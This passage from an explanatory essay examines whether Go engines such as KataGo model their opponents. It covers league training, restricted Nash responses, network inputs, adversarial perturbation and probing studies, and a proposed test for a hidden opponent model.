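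The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Hernandez and colleagues identify training each new best response as the bottleneck. AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised processors. As a rough guide for Go, the cyclic-attack adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, and about seven such adversaries would take as much computation as KataGo's whole training up to that point. The table of results also grows quickly, from 190 pairings for 20 strategies to 1,225 for 50. Researchers are still trying to make the method more efficient, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

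Even in 2025 and 2026, no work appears to have applied PSRO or league training to Go at full strength. The closest is the iterated adversarial training by Tseng and colleagues, which resembles a league with one main agent and a single line of exploiters. That training didn't make KataGo safe from attack, but a proper league might do better, since its exploiters could have separate origins. However, if training against one attack does little to help KataGo resist the next, a league would need a great many exploiters.

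A league changes only the games that the engine learns from, and not how its search chooses the opponent's moves.

### The price of a wrong model

The value of a position computed with an opponent model is never lower than its minimax value, because the minimax opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the engine. If the model is wrong, the value may be too high, and the engine may give up a sound move for winning chances it doesn't have.

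Donkers reports that this happened in Carmel and Markovitch's checkers experiments. Their search beat minimax when its model of the opponent was correct, but could do harm when the model was wrong. Iida and colleagues proposed weighing the possible gain from a move against the risk. In the trap example, the engine gains 0.27 if the opponent misses the refutation 70% of the time, and loses 0.08 if the opponent always finds it.

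Donkers also points to a risk from errors in the engine's own evaluation. Opponent-model search favours positions where V and W disagree because it treats the disagreement as the opponent's mistake, but sometimes the engine is wrong. If KataGo predicted a human's cyclic attack perfectly but still rated the ring as safe, it would count the attack as a series of wasted moves and might even encourage it.

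Exploiting one opponent can also expose the engine to others, as KataGo's adversary shows by losing to amateurs.

A restricted Nash response is a compromise between exploiting a model and staying safe. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced it in 2007 for poker. The engine assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p, and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the engine. It then chooses the strategy y that maximises

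p · u(y, model) + (1 − p) · min_q u(y, q).

With p = 0 this is the minimax strategy, and with p = 1 it is the best response to the model. If the model is a player who always chooses rock, the solution changes twice as p increases:

| Weight on the model, p | Strategy | Average against constant rock | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
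| Above 2/3 | Always paper | +1 | −1 |

The middle strategy achieves two thirds of the possible gain while risking one third of the possible loss. Getting the last third of the gain adds the remaining two thirds of the loss, because the engine must stop playing rock, its only protection against scissors.

Suppose the model again predicts that the opponent will miss the trap's refutation 70% of the time. The trap is worth 0.75p + 0.40(1 − p), which exceeds 0.48 once p is above about 23%. Setting the trap may still be the better choice when the model is more likely wrong than right, because the engine gains 0.27 if the model is right and loses only 0.08 if it is wrong.

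KataGo's settings for human opponents resemble a restricted Nash response with p = 0.8, but apply the weighting separately on every turn. If a refutation takes four precise moves, none of which the human network predicts, at most 0.2⁴ of the visits, or one in 625, would follow it to the end under KataGo's settings. In a restricted Nash response, the opponent is either the modelled player or the dangerous one for the whole game, so the refutation keeps its full 20% weight. KataGo's settings therefore give much weaker protection against a long plan, such as a cyclic attack.

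The stricter version is harder to search because the engine doesn't know which of the two opponents it is facing. This gives Go a kind of hidden information, like the cards in poker. *Opponent-model search in games with incomplete information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2023) proposes algorithms for finding optimal or robust strategies in games with hidden information, given a model of the opponent.

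The opponent's moves provide clues about which kind of player the engine is facing. Say the engine starts with p = 0.8, and the opponent plays a move that the modelled player would find 10% of the time and the dangerous player would find 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, p falls to 31%, and after a second such move it falls to 5%, when the trap is no longer worth setting. But an opponent who knows that the engine works this way can play a few weak moves early in the game, when they do little harm, and save the strong ones for when the engine sets a trap.

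## What the network can know about the player across the board

To adjust to an opponent during a game, an engine needs a running estimate of who the opponent is. Ordinary self-play engines have no component that makes one. However, neural networks often learn things that nobody programmed, so a network like KataGo's might have learned to judge opponents to some degree. This would require input that contains evidence about the opponent and training games that reward using it.

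### The inputs

Silver and colleagues list AlphaZero's input for Go as a stack of 17 grids the size of the board. The version of KataGo that Wu described in 2019 takes 18 grids and ten numbers that apply to the whole board.

| Information | AlphaZero | KataGo (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Stones | Both players' stones in the latest eight positions | Both players' stones now |
| Recent moves | Implied by the eight positions | The last five, including passes |
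| Colour to move | One grid | Implied by komi |
| Komi and rules | None | Komi, the rules on repetition, and whether a player may capture their own stones |
| Facts worked out from the board | None | Groups with few liberties, ladders, pass-alive areas and moves that the repetition rule forbids |

KataGo has since gained inputs for more rule options and for the playout doubling advantage. In chess, AlphaZero also has inputs for castling rights and the number of moves so far. Neither program has inputs for the opponent's name or rating, the time left on the clock, or the results of earlier games.

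Wu labels one of KataGo's input grids as the opponent's stones, but "opponent" only means the player who is not about to move, because the program presents every position from the perspective of the player to move. If KataGo is playing Black against a person, nothing in the input marks Black as the engine and White as the person. Even if the network had learned that people fall for a certain trap, it couldn't determine from the input which player was the person.

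The playout doubling advantage is a partial exception, because any nonzero setting has opposite signs on the engine's turns and the person's. But the operator or a fixed handicap rule sets the value, and KataGo never infers it from the opponent's play. According to lightvector, the input affects only networks trained with it.

### What carries over from one move to the next

The network's weights don't change during a game, so it can't store anything about the opponent in them. Its output depends only on the current input. If two opponents reach the same position by the same recent moves, under the same settings, the network's evaluation is the same.

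The rest of the program has some memory. It keeps the useful part of the search tree after each move, and KataGo also has an experimental cache, off by default, for people analysing games. If KataGo discovers an overlooked move deep in a variation, the cache helps it find the same tactic when the user steps back to an earlier position. Both kinds of memory are about positions. KataGo's *Releases* also describes an option for the operator to supply game records whose lines KataGo will avoid or favour. An operator could use this to prepare for a particular opponent, but KataGo would not do so by itself.

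The recent moves are the network's most direct evidence about the opponent. KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, a guide for programmers, recommends entering the moves that led to a position rather than just the stones, partly because the network may take the history into account. When it is KataGo's turn, three of the last five moves are the opponent's.

Even this evidence soon disappears as the search looks further ahead. One move ahead, the five most recent moves are four real ones and one that the search chose. Five moves ahead, KataGo's search has chosen all five, including two for the opponent, and the network evaluates the position as though the opponent had played those two. The real opponent's stones are still on the board, but the input no longer shows when they were played.

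### Why self-play doesn't teach a network to judge skill

In games between people, a bad move is evidence that more will follow. For illustration, suppose half of all players are weak and blunder on one move in ten, while the others blunder on one in a hundred. If a player blunders once in three observed moves, the chance that the player is weak is about 89%. Learning something like this would help a network trained on many human games predict who wins.

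In ordinary self-play, the same engine plays both sides from any position to the end of the game, even if one side seems to have blundered earlier. The position affects the result, but the skill suggested by recent moves does not, so training doesn't reward the network for estimating that skill.

The moves in KataGo's training games vary in quality, but most of this variation is a misleading guide to skill. The program decides at random on each turn whether to search fully or quickly, so a weak move after a quick search doesn't make the next one more likely to be weak. In some games it also plays random moves on purpose, then plays on at its usual strength. A network that treated strange moves as a sign of a weak player would make worse predictions in these games.

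In self-play, one side has a lasting advantage in strength only in games where the two sides search unequal amounts. In those games, the network already receives the exact ratio of their playouts through an input called the playout doubling advantage. When this input is zero, the two sides are equally strong, even if one of them seems to have just played badly.

KataGo's style can still change during a game in ways that look like a response to the opponent. Wu observes that strong players in many games prefer simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing. He gave KataGo's network a way to combine information from the whole board, which lets it do the same. Being behind is enough to explain why KataGo starts to complicate a game, so the change doesn't show that it is responding to a weakness in its opponent.

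### Positions with meaningless stones

The network does use recent moves, although it has little reason to learn about skill from them. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones to positions from real games and looked for cases where this made an engine blunder. The stones had to be meaningless, which they defined as changing the winning chances no more than a pass would. They checked this with a stronger version of KataGo, using 800 visits.

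The network's choice of move depends on the order of earlier moves as well as the stones on the board. In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo finds the move. After the researchers added two meaningless stones, KataGo with 50 visits instead saved four black stones elsewhere, a mistake that an amateur can recognise. But if the input shows White's stone at E3, near the group, as the latest move, the network finds E1 even without search.

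Lan and colleagues concluded that the network relies too heavily on the last move. They tested a simple remedy, which evaluates the position twice, with a different move last each time, and averages the two sets of move probabilities. The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which they could find at least one position where KataGo's choice of move went badly wrong:

| KataGo's search | One added stone | Two added stones |
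|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| None, averaged over two move orders | 58% | 89% |
| 25 visits | 79% | 100% |
| 50 visits | 21% | 68% |

With only 19 games, each one accounts for about five percentage points. The averaging helped about as much as a small search, but most of the games were still open to attack. The move order therefore explains only part of the problem.

The network probably uses the last move as a clue to where the urgent fighting is. This works well in self-play because a strong player chose that move for a reason. The same-player assumption therefore affects how the network uses the game's history as well as how it predicts the rest of the game. If an opponent in self-play ignores a threatened group, this suggests that the group was safe or worth little, whereas a beginner might not have seen the threat.

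Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the history implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could simply make it resign. With two added stones, each player appears to have wasted a turn, and with one, a player appears to have wasted a turn while the other passed, so the experiment can't separate the network's response to its opponent's poor move from its response to its own. It shows that history affects KataGo's choices, but not that KataGo uses history to estimate either player's skill.

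### The output that predicts the next player's move

KataGo's network does make one explicit prediction about the opponent. Alongside the probabilities for the player to move, it outputs a second set for the other player's reply. Wu trains this output by adding the following term to the quantity that training minimises:

−0.15 · Σ_m π_opp(m) · log π̂_opp(m).

Here π_opp(m) is the probability the search gives move m on the following turn, and π̂_opp(m) is the network's prediction of that probability one turn earlier. The factor of 0.15 gives the reply much less weight than the move the network has to choose.

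The extra task helps the network learn. In training runs of about two days, KataGo without this output ended up 74 Elo weaker, and Wu estimates it needed about 1.3 times as much computation to reach the same strength. He suggests that a program for a single-player task could also benefit from predicting its own future actions.

In self-play, predicting the opponent's reply means predicting one's own behaviour, because the search on the next turn uses the same network. KataGo's prediction of the reply is an opponent model only in the minimal sense that applies to every self-play engine, since it predicts what a copy would do. KataGo does not use this prediction when choosing moves. Using it would add little to the search, which already gets the priors for each reply by running the network on the position after the move.

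### A rule for opponents who copy

KataGo can respond to one habit of a particular opponent, which is playing mirror Go. A mirror player copies each of the other player's moves at the point rotated 180 degrees around the centre of the board. White benefits most from this, because White wins on komi if the two areas end up equal. The player being copied can break the pattern by taking the centre point, which has no opposite, but has to prepare for the right moment.

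In *Mirror Go as white*, a discussion on the Life in 19x19 forum, a player who copied KataGo's moves reported that the game stayed even for a long time. KataGo then set up an enormous capturing race and won it by taking the centre. Wu, posting as lightvector, replied that KataGo has special logic for mirror Go that gently nudges it towards this kind of plan. The nudge is much stronger in harder cases, such as when Black copies and also receives the komi. By default, the logic is on during games and off during analysis, because it distorts the reported winning chances.

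Wu programmed this rule by hand, and it works outside the network. It is close to a real opponent model, since it uses this opponent's earlier moves to prepare the engine for more of the same, but it covers only one habit. It also makes the forum player's game hard to interpret, because the plan might have come from the network, the rule or both.

Self-play is unlikely to teach a network much about copying an opponent's moves. Bill Spight, another forum member, argues in *What about mirror go?* that programs with similar training may share this weakness. If neither side tries copying, their games don't show when it works.

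Under most human rule sets, a second rule makes KataGo more likely to pass if the opponent has just passed and no useful moves remain, instead of first capturing dead stones. This is ordinary good manners between Go players, and KataGo does it for every opponent.

### What researchers have found inside these networks

A network might contain information about its opponent that isn't clear from its moves. Researchers look for this information with probes. They run the network on many positions, record its activations, and train a simple formula to predict some property of the position from those activations. If the formula works on new positions, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

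*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied this method at every block of layers and at many stages of training. The probes could predict many human chess concepts from the activations. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) did the same for the board game Hex, where AlphaZero's network represented short-term concepts well and long-term ones slightly less well.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe finds. The Hex study therefore also tested whether AlphaZero could use each concept to win. By the end of training, it could use every concept that helps a player. The full search passed these tests earlier in training than the policy network did.

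*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) examines how much of a habit lies in the network and how much comes from the search. Some of the networks in the study trained with a module that steered the search towards certain tactics. The study compares how often networks choose a correct move with the module on and off. Any difference between networks that remains with the module off must come from what they learned.

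These studies, like Wang and colleagues' discovery of channels that respond to rings, are about knowledge of the game. None of them tests for the opponent's skill or identity. A probe for skill would have nothing to predict in AlphaZero's own games, because both players are always equally good, so a researcher would have to train it on positions from other players' games.

The closest work to a probe for skill is Neubauer's *Strength Estimation in the Game of Go* (2024). Neubauer ran people's recent games through KataGo's network and fed the resulting activations into a second network, which learned to estimate each player's strength. He tested the estimates by using them to predict the results of later games, and compared them with Glicko-2, a standard rating system that uses only wins and losses.

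Neubauer's method and Glicko-2 predicted winners about equally well overall. Both had an average log-likelihood of −0.58, which corresponds to giving the eventual winner a probability of about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For players with few past games, Neubauer's method was better, at about 58% to Glicko-2's 53%, because it could use every move, not just the results.

KataGo's activations contain enough information for a second network to estimate a player's strength. This is unsurprising, since a network that evaluates positions well provides much of what is needed to recognise bad moves. But the second network combined evidence from hundreds of moves, and it learned to do so from the results of human games. KataGo's own network takes in five moves at a time and had no such training. Neubauer's results therefore don't show that KataGo represents its opponent's skill, or that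 it would play differently if it did.

### A test for a hidden opponent model

A decisive test would show the network the same board with different histories, some suggesting a strong opponent and others a weak one. This is possible because KataGo's input shows the order of only the last five moves. The test could use a position with Black to move in which one white stone is a wasted move. In one history, White played that stone early in the game and a sensible move two turns ago. In the other, those two moves are swapped. The stones, Black's recent moves and White's latest move are the same in both. White's latest move must stay the same because Lan and colleagues found that it strongly affects the network.

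The board also has to stay the same because a difference in skill affects the positions that arise. Lan and colleagues generated games between a strong version of KataGo and a weaker one. In the 20 games where the weaker side had only five visits per move, adding one stone never made KataGo's network choose a losing move. They suggest that the winner in such one-sided games is too obvious. Someone comparing positions from different games could easily mistake an effect like this for a judgement about the players.

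If the network contains a hidden opponent model, the version with White's recent mistake should change several things:

- The value output should give Black a better chance of winning.
- The policy output should favour moves that make the game more complicated.
- The prediction of White's reply should give more probability to inferior moves.
- A probe trained on the activations should be able to tell apparently weak opponents from strong ones, including on boards it has not seen before.

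Changing KataGo's strength setting from 0 to +3 shows how the outputs and activations change when the network treats the opponent as weaker. If a history full of poor moves changes them in a similar way, the network is probably inferring weakness from the history. If the two changes are unrelated, the network may only be reacting to where the recent moves were.

Two further checks would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to give Black the recent mistakes instead. If the network estimates skill from past moves, it should then lower its estimate of Black's chances. If it only reacts to unusual histories, its estimate might shift the same way whichever player made the mistakes. The second check is to repeat the test on a network trained on human games without the players' ranks. Estimating skill would help that network make better predictions, so if the test finds no effect there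 either, it is probably not sensitive enough.

The test would not be difficult, since anyone can enter different move orders into KataGo and compare the policy and value, and Neubauer has already extracted the activations for another purpose. No published study appears to have run it, although one may exist outside the better-known work on these engines. Given how KataGo trains, histories probably change its choice of moves by drawing attention to one part of the board, while the opponent's apparent skill probably has little or no consistent effect.
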